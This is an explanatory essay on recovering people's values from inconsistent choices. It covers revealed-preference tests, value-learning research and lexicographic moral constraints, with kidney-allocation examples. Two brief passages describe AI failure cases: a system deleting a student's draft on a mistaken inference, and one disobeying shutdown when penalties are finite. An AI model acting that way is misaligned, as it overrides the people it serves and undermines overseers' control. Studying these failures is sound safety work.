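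GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so economists use the *Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (CCEI) to measure how close a person came to passing. They multiply every budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and count a chosen bundle as preferred only to bundles that cost no more than the reduced budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. At e = 0.9, the donor's reduced budget is 9 and the other bundle still costs less than that, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, the other bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so the two choices are compatible with indifference and the donor's CCEI is 0.8. Researchers now give the same test to language models.

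### A principle that fails the test

The donor may not have made a mistake. Suppose delivery costs more in one region because floods have destroyed its roads, and the donor believes that people who are hard to reach need help more. The donor's rule is to send twice as much to the region where delivery costs more. That region is the north on the first occasion and the south on the second, so the rule produces exactly the choices in the table.

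Afriat's theorem assumes that prices limit what a person can buy without affecting what the person wants, but this donor treats the price as evidence of need. If the researcher describes each choice as "4 tonnes to the region that is harder to reach and 2 to the other", the donor chose the same thing twice and the contradiction disappears.

If every choice gets its own description, no behaviour counts as inconsistent, so a defender of the test could object that a new description can excuse anything. The donor's rule is less arbitrary because it can be used to predict other choices. It implies an equal split when the prices are equal, and 4 tonnes north and 2 south when the prices are 3 and 1 and the budget is 14. But someone who had misread the price list as a list of needs might make all the same choices. One could show the donor the conflict and ask whether they want to revise either choice,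 but that uses information beyond the choices.

Following the rule also means sending less in total. On the first occasion, the donor could have sent 2 tonnes north and 6 south, which is 8 tonnes instead of 6. Whether fairness justifies that loss is a moral question that can't be settled by testing choices against GARP. A donor who always spent everything on the cheaper region, abandoning whoever was hard to reach, would pass with a CCEI of 1, and so would a donor who always sent equal amounts to both regions.

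Some principles that respond to prices still satisfy GARP. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys (1, 1) when both prices are 1 and (2, 2) when both prices are 2. Exchanging the two purchases would cut the total cost from 10 to 8, but the choices satisfy GARP because the larger bundle was too expensive on the first occasion. The paper compares this to eating better during a festival even though food costs more then. Similarly, a donor can give more in hard times and still satisfy GARP, but may violate it by giving more to places where conditions are hard.

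### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many empirical papers interpret a critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) of 0.8 to mean that a person wasted 20 percent of their budget. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) objects that waste requires a goal the person could have reached more cheaply. The goal can't be utility, since the choices fit no utility function.

The index also doesn't measure how much the person could save by buying the same bundles at better times. Exchanging the relief donor's two purchases would cut the total cost by 20 percent, from 20 to 16. Echenique gives another pair of choices with a CCEI of 0.8 for which the saving would be 35 percent. The index measures only the smallest budget adjustment that removes the contradiction, so it can miss how large the rest of the inconsistency is.

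Polisson and Quah defend a more careful reading of the CCEI. If it is 0.8, then under some utility function the person could never have saved appreciably more than 20 percent on any single choice and been just as well off. Under every utility function in which more is better, they could also have saved about 20 percent or more on at least one choice. Echenique accepts this wording and recommends it to other researchers.

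Echenique also objects to using the index to compare people, and his objection applies even under the more careful reading. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who have the same two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. In another of his examples, the person whose two sets of preferences differ more gets the higher score.

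This matters for training data because Alice and Bob need different treatment. Leaving out one of Alice's ten choices makes the rest consistent, but the researcher would have to leave out five of Bob's, which amounts to choosing between two sets of values. The number of choices that must be left out is a standard index, named after the economists Houtman and Maks. It distinguishes Alice from Bob, which the CCEI does not, but the researcher cannot use it to decide which of Bob's two sets to keep.

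### What passing leaves open

Passing GARP shows that some utility function fits the choices but, as Andrews notes, does not identify which one. Suppose a donor with a budget of 10 sends 5 tonnes to each region when both prices are 1. That choice fits a donor who cares only about the region that receives less, one who maximises the product of the two amounts, and one who cares only about the total. If the northern price rises to 2, the first donor sends 3.3 tonnes to each region, the second sends 2.5 north and 5 south, and the third sends all 10 south. A model fitted to the original choice could encode any of these moral views.

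More budgets narrow the range only if they are well chosen. If the prices stay the same and only the total budget changes, nobody who spends all the money can fail GARP. Even with the two sets of prices in the relief example, a donor who splits each budget between the regions at random, with every split equally likely, will usually pass. They fail only if they spend more than two-thirds of the budget on the more expensive region both times, which has a 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 chance of happening.

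Short sets of pairwise comparisons have the same weakness. If a coin toss decides each of the three pairs among three patients, the choices form a transitive ranking 75 percent of the time. With eight patients and 28 pairs, this happens about once in 6,700 attempts. Consistent choices are good evidence of a ranking only if random choices would have had a fair chance of being inconsistent.

Choices can satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and still violate the axioms behind expected utility, such as independence. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito) applied a new measure to three large experiments on risk and uncertainty and found that many participants' choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility.

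### Practice and indifference

People may contradict themselves at first because they haven't yet worked out what they want. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) tested this in *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* by asking 308 people in the UK and Germany to choose among money lotteries. Each person saw 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, without learning the outcome of any choice. At the end, one of the 75 decisions was paid out. Participants could also put off a decision, but they paid a fee of 0.50 pounds or euros if that decision was the one selected for payment.

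An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gives the results for each round of 15 menus.

| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 decisions fit one ranking without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence of irrelevant alternatives | 62% | 33% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Put off at least one decision | 16% | 15% |
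| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Luck explains little of this. In the researchers' simulations, simulated participants who chose at random seldom came within one decision of fitting a ranking, whereas 78.5 percent of the real participants did in the last round. The menu order was the same in the first and last rounds, so it can't explain the difference between them.

People became more consistent with practice, but as in the kidney studies, they may have been either settling on a view or adopting a simple rule to save effort. The experiment was also about money, so moral choices may not become more consistent in the same way.

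Practice hardly changed how willing participants were to put off decisions. About 40 percent of all postponements were on one pair of lotteries with awkward probabilities, where neither was clearly better. Twenty people put off that decision every time. Dohmen and Gerasimou see this as possible support for economist Amartya Sen's distinction between not having ranked two options yet and holding that they cannot be ranked. But that pair was also the most complicated and had the lowest stakes, so some participants may have thought the choice wasn't worth the effort.

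The number of people who count as consistent also depends on how a researcher treats indifference. If each person must have a strict ranking, with no ties, only 34 of the 308 participants (11 percent) were consistent across all 75 decisions. Dohmen and Gerasimou also combined each person's five answers to a menu and treated every lottery the person had ever chosen from it as equally acceptable. Someone who chose A three times and B twice would count as indifferent between them. Under this method, 80 participants (26 percent) were consistent throughout.

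Some reversals remain inconsistent even when ties are allowed. If a person counts as indifferent between A and B in a pair, they must also treat them as equals in every larger menu, so always choosing A from a menu of four that includes B would count as a contradiction. The rule can also be too strict, because someone who is indifferent between two options and tosses a fair coin each time has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the same one all five times.

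People who can't detect small differences would also fail. Suppose someone can't tell apart waits that differ by one year but can tell apart waits that differ by two. They are indifferent between patients who have waited 5 and 6 years, and between those who have waited 6 and 7, but prefer a patient who has waited 7 years to one who has waited 5. No ranking with ties fits these answers, but a model with a threshold for noticeable differences does, such as one that Benavoli and Azzimonti describe.

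Even when a person's choices are consistent with a ranking that allows ties, they may not reveal that person's exact preferences. Of the 80 consistent participants, 65 also passed the researchers' tests for random utility, so their reversals could have come from indifference or from noise. The menus covered only a small part of the possible combinations of seven lotteries, and Dohmen and Gerasimou found that between 3 and 173 rankings could fit a single person's choices.

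### Conditions for recovery

A researcher can recover one person's preferences from inconsistent choices only if all of the following conditions hold, though some apply only to certain kinds of data.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The person has one ranking, and it stays the same. | The majority answers reflect the view the person held longest, or go round in a circle. |
| The person picks the better option more than half the time in every pair. | More answers make the wrong ranking look more certain. |
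| Errors are independent from one answer to the next. | A remembered mistake looks like a firm preference. |
| The description of each option includes everything the person cares about. | A principle, such as sending more help where it is dearer, looks like a contradiction. |
| People can express indifference or decline to choose. | Coin tosses enter the data as preferences or errors. |
| The questions cover the whole range of options. | Several rankings fit the answers and disagree about cases that nobody asked about. |
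| Random answers would probably fail the test. | Someone with no preferences passes by luck. |
| The utility function belongs to a suitable class, such as one with no sudden jumps. | A strict order of priority becomes a set of weights that gets some cases wrong. |
| The researcher fixes the scale of the scores. | The ranking may be right while the differences between scores mean nothing. |

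## Can choices alone show what is a value and what is a mistake?

Choices alone cannot show what is a value and what is a mistake, because any pattern of choices fits many combinations of what a person values and how well they act on it, including combinations with opposite values. To tell them apart, a researcher has to assume something about how people choose, or ask people which of their choices they stand by.

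Methods for recovering a ranking from noisy answers assume that the person usually picks the better option. If the person usually picked the worse one, the same answers would imply the opposite ranking.

### One choice, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. The *reward function* scores every action in every situation and represents the person's values. The *planner* turns those scores into actions and represents how the person chooses, including skill, habits and biases. A researcher sees only the behaviour, so any pair of reward function and planner that would produce it could explain it.

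Suppose a person gives the only kidney to Patient A rather than Patient B. At least three pairs explain the choice.

| What the person wants | Scores for A and B | How the person chooses | Who gets the kidney from a system that maximises these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to have the kidney | 1 and 0 | Picks the higher score | A |
| A not to have the kidney | −1 and 0 | Picks the lower score | B |
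| Nothing | 0 and 0 | Picks A out of habit, whatever the scores | Either |

Opposite goals can lead to the same action in ordinary situations, not just in cases that seem absurd, like wanting B to have the kidney and reliably giving it to A. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because a better hand is so unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he is betting so confidently.

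Watching Alice play more hands, especially ones where she knew Bob's cards, would help us understand her only because we also assume that she is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if a researcher knew what a person would do in every possible situation, every reward function would still have some planner that produces exactly that behaviour. The proof needs only one example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always does what the person would do.

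When the planner is unknown, the ambiguity about a person's values matters, and observing more situations doesn't resolve it. Two more familiar ambiguities are easier to deal with. Adding 10 to every score leaves the person's preferences unchanged, so that ambiguity is harmless. If two sets of values differ only in situations that nobody has observed, the researcher can observe those situations.

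The possible harm is large. *Regret* is the best score a system could have achieved minus the score it did achieve. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. In the kidney case, suppose that scores run from −1 to 1. If the system gives the kidney to A and the true scores are −1 for A and 1 for B, the regret is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin would lower the average regret to 1, and no other rule has a lower average regret in its worst case.

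### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A learning algorithm can apply it by favouring explanations that take less computer code to write down. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour doesn't single out the right one. For any pair that fits, including the true one, running the planner on the scores produces the behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three kinds of explanation in the table. For example, an explanation in which the person wants nothing sets every score to zero and has the planner copy the behaviour. As programs, these artificial pairs are therefore at most slightly longer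 than the simplest pair that fits. The proof assumes a programming language in which the extra steps are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse the sign of every score and replace "pick the highest" with "pick the lowest", the predicted choices stay the same and the description is about as long.

The paper also argues that the right pair is probably more complex than the artificial ones. A description of behaviour has to include how much people pay for things, but the right pair must also record how much of each price is a mistake. In one experiment, the amounts people were willing to pay varied with the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The paper presents the claim that such details make the right pair more complex as a conjecture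 and does not prove it.

This part of the argument is weaker. A person's behaviour comes from a brain that may contain something like values and methods of pursuing them, so the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour might include the correct pair of values and methods. The artificial pairs would then have to contain that program too, and would be slightly longer. This could be true even if human values and biases are complicated, because other ways of producing the same behaviour may be more complicated still.

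A preference for simplicity seems to serve physicists well, but that does not show that it can separate a person's values from their mistakes. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use any description that predicts them correctly, even one with empty starting conditions and a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen. A system that acts on a person's values needs the right division between values and mistakes, even if every division gives the same predictions. Simplicity also does almost nothing to rule out reversed values, because the reversed pair of values and mistakes has a description nearly as short as the original's, however short that is.

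Other restrictions on complexity don't help much. Limiting only the complexity of the values favours the explanation that the person wants nothing, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the one in which they want exactly what they do. Requiring the values and the planner to be equally complex would exclude both explanations, but would allow mixtures, such as someone who follows habit in half of all situations and gets what they want in the rest.

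Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning system needs *normative assumptions* about which values are likely and what counts as choosing sensibly. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share such assumptions.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision might also help. If we could see that Alice had calculated the odds from her cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which processes in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, and we can't learn that from her choices.

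### Assuming particular biases

A researcher can make progress by deciding in advance which mistakes people are likely to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model of a person who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. Given a few observed choices, the model calculates which combinations of preferences, beliefs and weaknesses best explain them.

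The model represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110. But on the thirtieth day the $100 is available immediately, so they take it instead.

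In one test, a character on a map went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a long detour that avoided a donut shop. A model that treats mistakes as random noise infers that the character prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59 percent probability that the character prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who wants to eat there but expects to give in to temptation if they pass the donut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 percent also inferred a preference for the café.

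That is only 27 people out of 50, which could easily be luck. Another experiment gives better evidence that the model matches how people reason. After seeing signs that the character preferred the café, 120 people rated several explanations for a new trip, and they gave the highest ratings to those about yielding to temptation or avoiding it. But this agreement shows only that people make assumptions similar to the model's. Neither the model's answers nor people's could be checked against the character's real preferences, because the character had none. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority.

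False beliefs are fairly easy to account for in moral choices. Someone who gives a kidney to A because they wrongly think B's body would reject it may care about both patients equally. Temptation is harder to account for. If a doctor favours the patient in the next room over a distant one who would benefit more, the reason may be a weakness, like the detour-taker's weakness for donuts, or loyalty to someone in the doctor's care. A researcher who lists this preference as a bias has made a moral judgement before looking at any data.

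### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid such lists by having a neural network learn how a person plans. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but that assumption is not enough by itself. One of their methods also uses tasks in which the researcher knows what the person wants. The network learns the person's mistakes from those tasks, then uses what it learned to infer the person's goals in other tasks. Another method uses no known goals but assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the network starts as a perfect planner and then adjusts.

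The researchers tested these methods on simulated people who moved around a grid with rewards and penalties on some squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of them also made random errors. The table shows how much of the available reward a system would earn, on average, by acting on the goals it had inferred.

| Method | Assumption about the person | Share of possible reward |
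|---|---|---|
| Treat the person as optimal | Makes no mistakes | 67% |
| Treat the person as noisy | Makes random mistakes, and costly ones less often | 80% |
| Learn the planner from known goals | Plans the same way in every task, with known goals in some | 90% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting from a perfect planner | Plans the same way in every task and is close to optimal | 86% |
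| Learn planner and goals together, starting from nothing | Plans the same way in every task | 3% |

The method that started from nothing shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. When simulated people planned perfectly, it predicted 72 percent of their moves on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from a perfect planner. But the goals it inferred earned 3 percent of the possible reward, while the other version's goals earned more than 88 percent. A developer who chose the better predictor would have picked the method that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Researchers also commonly judge models of kidney decisions by how well they predict people's choices.

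Learning the biases also reduced the reward earned, because the neural network could plan only approximately. When a simulated person planned perfectly, a program that planned exactly earned 98 percent of the possible reward, and the learning methods earned about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks could reduce the loss, but learning the biases would still require the assumptions.

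Cases in which people's goals are known are hard to find in ethics. A researcher could instruct people to choose whichever patient would gain the most years of life, then count how often they fail. This would measure how well people follow an instruction, which may have little to do with the mistakes they make when deciding what matters. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

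Assuming that people are close to optimal seems reasonable for finding a route across a grid, where someone who wants to reach a square usually will. It seems less reasonable for moral choices, where it means that people mostly do what they believe is right. A preference that nearly everyone acts on but few would defend, such as favouring attractive patients, would then count as a value.

### When the assumed model is wrong

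A system that assumes the wrong bias can draw strange conclusions about what a person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A system that accounted for how often people underestimate such work would infer that the student wanted to finish on time, but one that attributed the lateness to a taste for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

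Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of bias distorts the values inferred from behaviour. They simulated people in small artificial worlds and a driving simulator, assigning them values and biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then inferred each person's values from behaviour, sometimes with the correct model of the bias and sometimes with a standard model that allows only for random noise.

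The standard model sometimes assigned a lower probability to the person's true values after observing their behaviour than before. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A model that treats all mistakes as random infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one, and it assigns this conclusion a higher probability with more observations of the same kind.

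In many of the tests, a model that assumed the person was short-sighted gave better results than the noise model, even when the assumed degree of short-sightedness was wrong. This is encouraging, because nobody can measure a real person's biases exactly. But the model still had to include roughly the right kind of mistake.

Chan and colleagues also found that imperfect behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour if the system models the imperfection correctly. A perfectly rational person who prefers Patient A always chooses A, whether A's claim is slightly stronger or much stronger. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry formula chooses A more often as the gap between the patients' scores widens, so a model can estimate the gap from the rate of "errors". If the person wavers for some other reason, the estimate may be meaningless.

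The researchers used simulations because real people's values can't be looked up. To check a method on real people, a researcher would first have to infer their values by some other method, which would rely on its own assumptions.

### Asking people which choices they stand by

A researcher can show people a conflict in their choices and ask what they want to do about it, rather than guess which choices are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly university students, who chose among lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

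Participants first decided which rules they wanted to follow. Under the transitivity rule, if they chose lottery X over Y and Y over Z, the experimenters would choose X over Z for them. Participants could accept the rule or make the choice themselves, without knowing which lotteries it would apply to. They then answered 33 lottery questions, many of which earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

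People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, so the researchers also included the opposite of each axiom. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who chooses X over Y and Y over Z would choose Z over X.

Three of the six axioms were transitivity, independence and independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Stochastic dominance* requires choosing the lottery that offers a better chance of exceeding any given prize. Under *branch independence*, if two lotteries share a component, replacing it in both with something else doesn't change which is better. *Consistency* means always choosing the same option from the same pair.

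| Axiom | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Accepted it, then broke it at least once | Conflicts where people changed their choices to fit | Conflicts where people dropped the axiom | Conflicts left as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 9% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
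| Independence | 83% | 14% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 5% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

The fourth column, on breaking an axiom, doesn't compare the axioms well, because some axioms had more questions than others. The last three columns leave out a few conflicts, in which people either changed both the axiom and their choices or made changes that left the two inconsistent.

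Across all six axioms, people changed their choices in 47 percent of conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13 percent and left 37 percent unresolved. Accepting an axiom made almost no difference to whether people followed it. People broke axioms they had accepted 30 percent of the time and axioms they had declined 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The consistency result is the closest to the repeated kidney questions. When people saw that they had given two different answers to the same question, they usually changed one to match the other. They seem to have regarded the inconsistency as a mistake. Unlike repeated answers alone, their revisions also showed which answer they now preferred.

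Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a change of choice as an admission that the original was a mistake, but they warn against generalising from their results. They had selected questions to provoke violations, so they could not say whether people usually become more or less cautious on reflection. They cite a 2019 study by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball as a step towards an answer. It examined people's risky investment decisions before and after they had a chance to reconcile them.

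### How much of the revision was agreement?

People who change a choice to fit a rule may be recognising a mistake, or they may be going along with whatever rule they are shown. The opposite axioms help to tell these apart. When people resolved a conflict by changing only their choices or only the rule, they changed their choices 79 percent of the time for the real axioms and 36 percent for the opposites. The difference is large, but 36 percent is high for rules that the researchers designed to be unappealing.

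The difference disappeared in an online study of independence with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 percent of conflicts, whether the axiom was independence or its opposite. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit independence (36 percent) than to drop the axiom (17 percent). Above-average scorers were about equally likely to do either (27 and 30 percent). If reflection reliably led people to accept independence, we would expect higher scorers to side with it more often than lower scorers, though the test only roughly measures how much someone thought about these particular choices.

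*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data one axiom at a time, adjusting for some people having contributed many more conflicts than others. It found that people favoured the real axiom over its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The evidence on some of the others is limited because so few people accepted the opposites. For consistency, there were only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, too few to show much either way.

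The French team then ran a new online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. Participants who had accepted the axiom but broken it changed their choices to fit it in 21 percent of cases on average, compared with 7 percent for its opposite. The gap was in the same direction as in the original laboratory experiment, but much smaller, since the laboratory figures were 71 and 17 percent. Online, 78 percent of people accepted the axiom and 51 percent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 percent accepted both, even though they contradict each other. Many of these people probably hadn't understood the rules or weren't paying attention.

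Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate the independence axiom often reject it. They cite Humphrey and Kruse, who found in 2024 that people continued to violate independence after reading arguments for it, as Slovic and Tversky had found in 1974. But Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may leave conflicts between their choices and the axiom unresolved because the lotteries are too complicated for them to see the problem. A model should learn to violate independence as people do if they reject the axiom, but not if they are confused.

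Stochastic dominance rules out choosing a lottery that offers a worse chance of every prize, and hardly anyone would defend such a choice. Yet people left 49 percent of dominance conflicts unresolved and dropped the axiom in another 21 percent. Both figures are slightly higher than those for independence. Confusion or lack of effort must explain much of this, so leaving a conflict unresolved, or even dropping an axiom, is weak evidence that someone objects to the axiom on principle.

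### From lotteries to patients

These experiments were all about money, and moral choices differ in ways that affect the method. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that their experiment cannot identify a preference for randomising, so it can't detect one of the best moral reasons for violating independence, the wish to toss a coin between two equally deserving patients.

The measure of whether people accept a rule also suits choices about money better than ethical choices. Participants accepted a rule by letting it choose for them, which risks little if the worst outcome is a smaller prize. A doctor might agree with a rule for allocating kidneys but still believe that a person should make each decision, and would then count as rejecting the rule.

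Payment also gave participants a reason to resist a bad suggestion, because following it could leave them with a lottery they didn't want. Survey questions about who should get a kidney have to be hypothetical, so people lose nothing by changing an answer to please the experimenter, and they may want to appear principled. Even neutral wording can't entirely prevent this, because showing people that two of their answers conflict suggests that at least one needs correcting.

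People may also revise the principle instead of the choice. Suppose a participant says that past drinking should not count against a patient, then repeatedly gives the kidney to the lighter drinker. On noticing this, the participant might decide that prejudice had influenced those choices and change them. Or they might decide that the principle was too broad, because a patient who still drinks heavily could damage the new kidney. Both responses are reasonable, so a researcher who always treated the principle as correct would sometimes override a considered judgment with an overly broad rule.

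Philosophers call it *reflective equilibrium* when a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after such adjustments. Armstrong and Mindermann mention it as one proposal for identifying what people value, but object that it is underdefined and disputed. They also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values shift with small details such as the order of the questions. A person might therefore keep whichever the survey asked about first, the principle about drinking or the choices.

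A revised answer is also behaviour, and could come from insight, tiredness or a wish to please. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the later choice is closer to what people want, because by then people have seen the conflict as well as everything they saw before. This is reasonable, and weaker than assuming that people choose well at first, but choices alone can't confirm it.

Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts in their own data. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of following a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. Someone who keeps two conflicting answers about kidney patients at the end of a long survey may be standing by a principle that the researcher's rules left out, or may want to finish.

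## How can a moral constraint be told from noise?

The clearest sign of a constraint is that a person keeps to a rule however much they could gain by breaking it. Someone who weighs the rule against other things breaks it more often as the gain grows, while someone with a constraint breaks it only by mistake, about as often for a large gain as for a small one. This difference doesn't show up in questions with little at stake, because both people answer them the same way.

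### Forms a principle can take

Suppose a hospital has promised its only kidney to Patient A, and doctors then find that Patient B would gain more years of life from it. One doctor may believe that no benefit can justify taking back a promised kidney, which is an *absolute prohibition*. Another may believe that a large enough benefit can justify it, which is a *rule with a threshold*.

A person with a *priority order* ranks values and uses a lower value only to break ties in a higher one. This is also called a *lexicographic* order, because words in a dictionary are sorted the same way, by the second letter only when the first letters match. Other people refuse to rank some options at all, and decision theorists call their preferences *incomplete*.

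| Principle | Kidney example | Axiom it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | Never take back a promised kidney. | Continuity |
| Rule with a threshold | Take it back only if B would gain at least 40 more years than A. | None, if the person treats risk in the standard way |
| Priority order | The longest wait comes first, and dependents only break ties. | Continuity |
| Refusal to rank | Nobody may judge one patient's claim against another's. | Completeness |

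Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of three options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose patient X has waited seven years and has two dependents, Y has waited seven years and has none, and Z has waited three years. A doctor with the priority order in the table ranks them X, Y, Z. Any gamble that might give the kidney to Z lowers the recipient's average waiting time, so the doctor considers it worse than Y even if Z's chance is one in a billion. A doctor who takes an absolute prohibition literally likewise rejects any gamble that might break the promise.

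A score can represent the threshold rule by subtracting a fixed amount for a broken promise. But the Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that broken promises become steadily more common as the gain approaches the threshold. A doctor who follows the rule would break a promise as rarely for a gain of 35 years as for a gain of 5.

### A large weight and unexplained errors

A weighted sum can copy a priority order if the features take only a few values. For example, if waits are in whole years and nobody has more than four dependents, giving 5 points per year and 1 per dependent ranks every pair correctly. Problems arise when the person makes mistakes.

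Suppose someone with this priority order picks the wrong patient 5 percent of the time, whatever the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 5 percent error rate means a gap of 2.94 between the two patients' scores. If the patients differ only by one dependent, that dependent must add 2.94 to the score. If one patient has waited a year longer and the other has four more dependents, the gap must again be 2.94, so a year of waiting must add 2.94 + 4 × 2.94 = 14.7. With that weight, the model predicts that when two patients differ only by a year's wait, the person will choose wrongly once in 2.4 million choices, rather than the true rate of one in 20.

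No set of weights fits all these pairs. Each mistake on the last kind of pair adds a penalty of 14.7 in training, compared with 3.0 for a mistake the model had given a 5 percent chance. Training reduces these penalties by shrinking the weight on waiting time, but the model then wrongly predicts that enough dependents would outweigh an extra year. The final weight on waiting is still large, and many errors remain unexplained.

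A large weight can also fail when nobody makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that should always obey an instruction to shut down. A fixed penalty for disobeying has to exceed everything the system could gain by continuing, and that total grows with the number of tasks. Similarly, a penalty of 100 points for a broken promise protects Patient A against 99 patients who would each gain 1 point, but not against 101. An infinite penalty doesn't help, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so the system could no longer rank a better task above a worse one. Benavoli and colleagues instead recommend separate scores listed in order of priority, where each score counts only when the options tie on every score above it.

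*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) describes a way to learn an ordered list of priorities from choices, including contradictory ones. The method looks for the ordered scores that represent the choices as accurately as possible. It will return a best-fitting order even for someone who has no such priorities, so the result isn't evidence that the person has them.

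Refusing to rank produces a different kind of apparent error. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utilities, such as one for need and one for benefit. When the two disagree and the person has to choose anyway, they combine them with a weight that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. If A's advantages over B on the two utilities are d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub>, then approximately

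P(A over B) = Φ( (t × d<sub>1</sub> + (1 − t) × d<sub>2</sub>) / (τ × |d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>|) )

where t is the usual weight on the first utility, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Take t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. If A is ahead by 3 on need and behind by 2 on benefit, the average advantage is 0.5 and the person picks A 84 percent of the time. If A is ahead by 0.8 on need and 0.2 on benefit, the average advantage is also 0.5, but the person practically always picks A.

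A model with a single score would predict the same amount of wavering in both pairs, so more wavering where values conflict is a sign of incomplete preferences. A researcher can look for this sign only after identifying the person's separate values.

### Twenty questions about a promise

Two explanations of a doctor's choices can be compared directly. Under the first, the doctor has an absolute prohibition on taking back a promised kidney but slips 5 percent of the time. Under the second, the doctor makes a trade-off that follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Each extra year of life that B would gain adds 0.1 to the score for giving B the kidney, as in the example at the start, and breaking the promise subtracts 3.44. The chance of a broken promise is then

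1 / (1 + e^−(0.1 × extra years − 3.44))

which is 5 percent for a gain of 5 years and 80 percent for a gain of 48 years, as might happen if B is a small child.

Suppose the doctor answers 20 questions with 48 years at stake and breaks the promise once. The probability of exactly one broken promise is

- with a prohibition: 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.38
- with a trade-off: 20 × 0.8 × 0.2¹⁹ = 0.0000000000008

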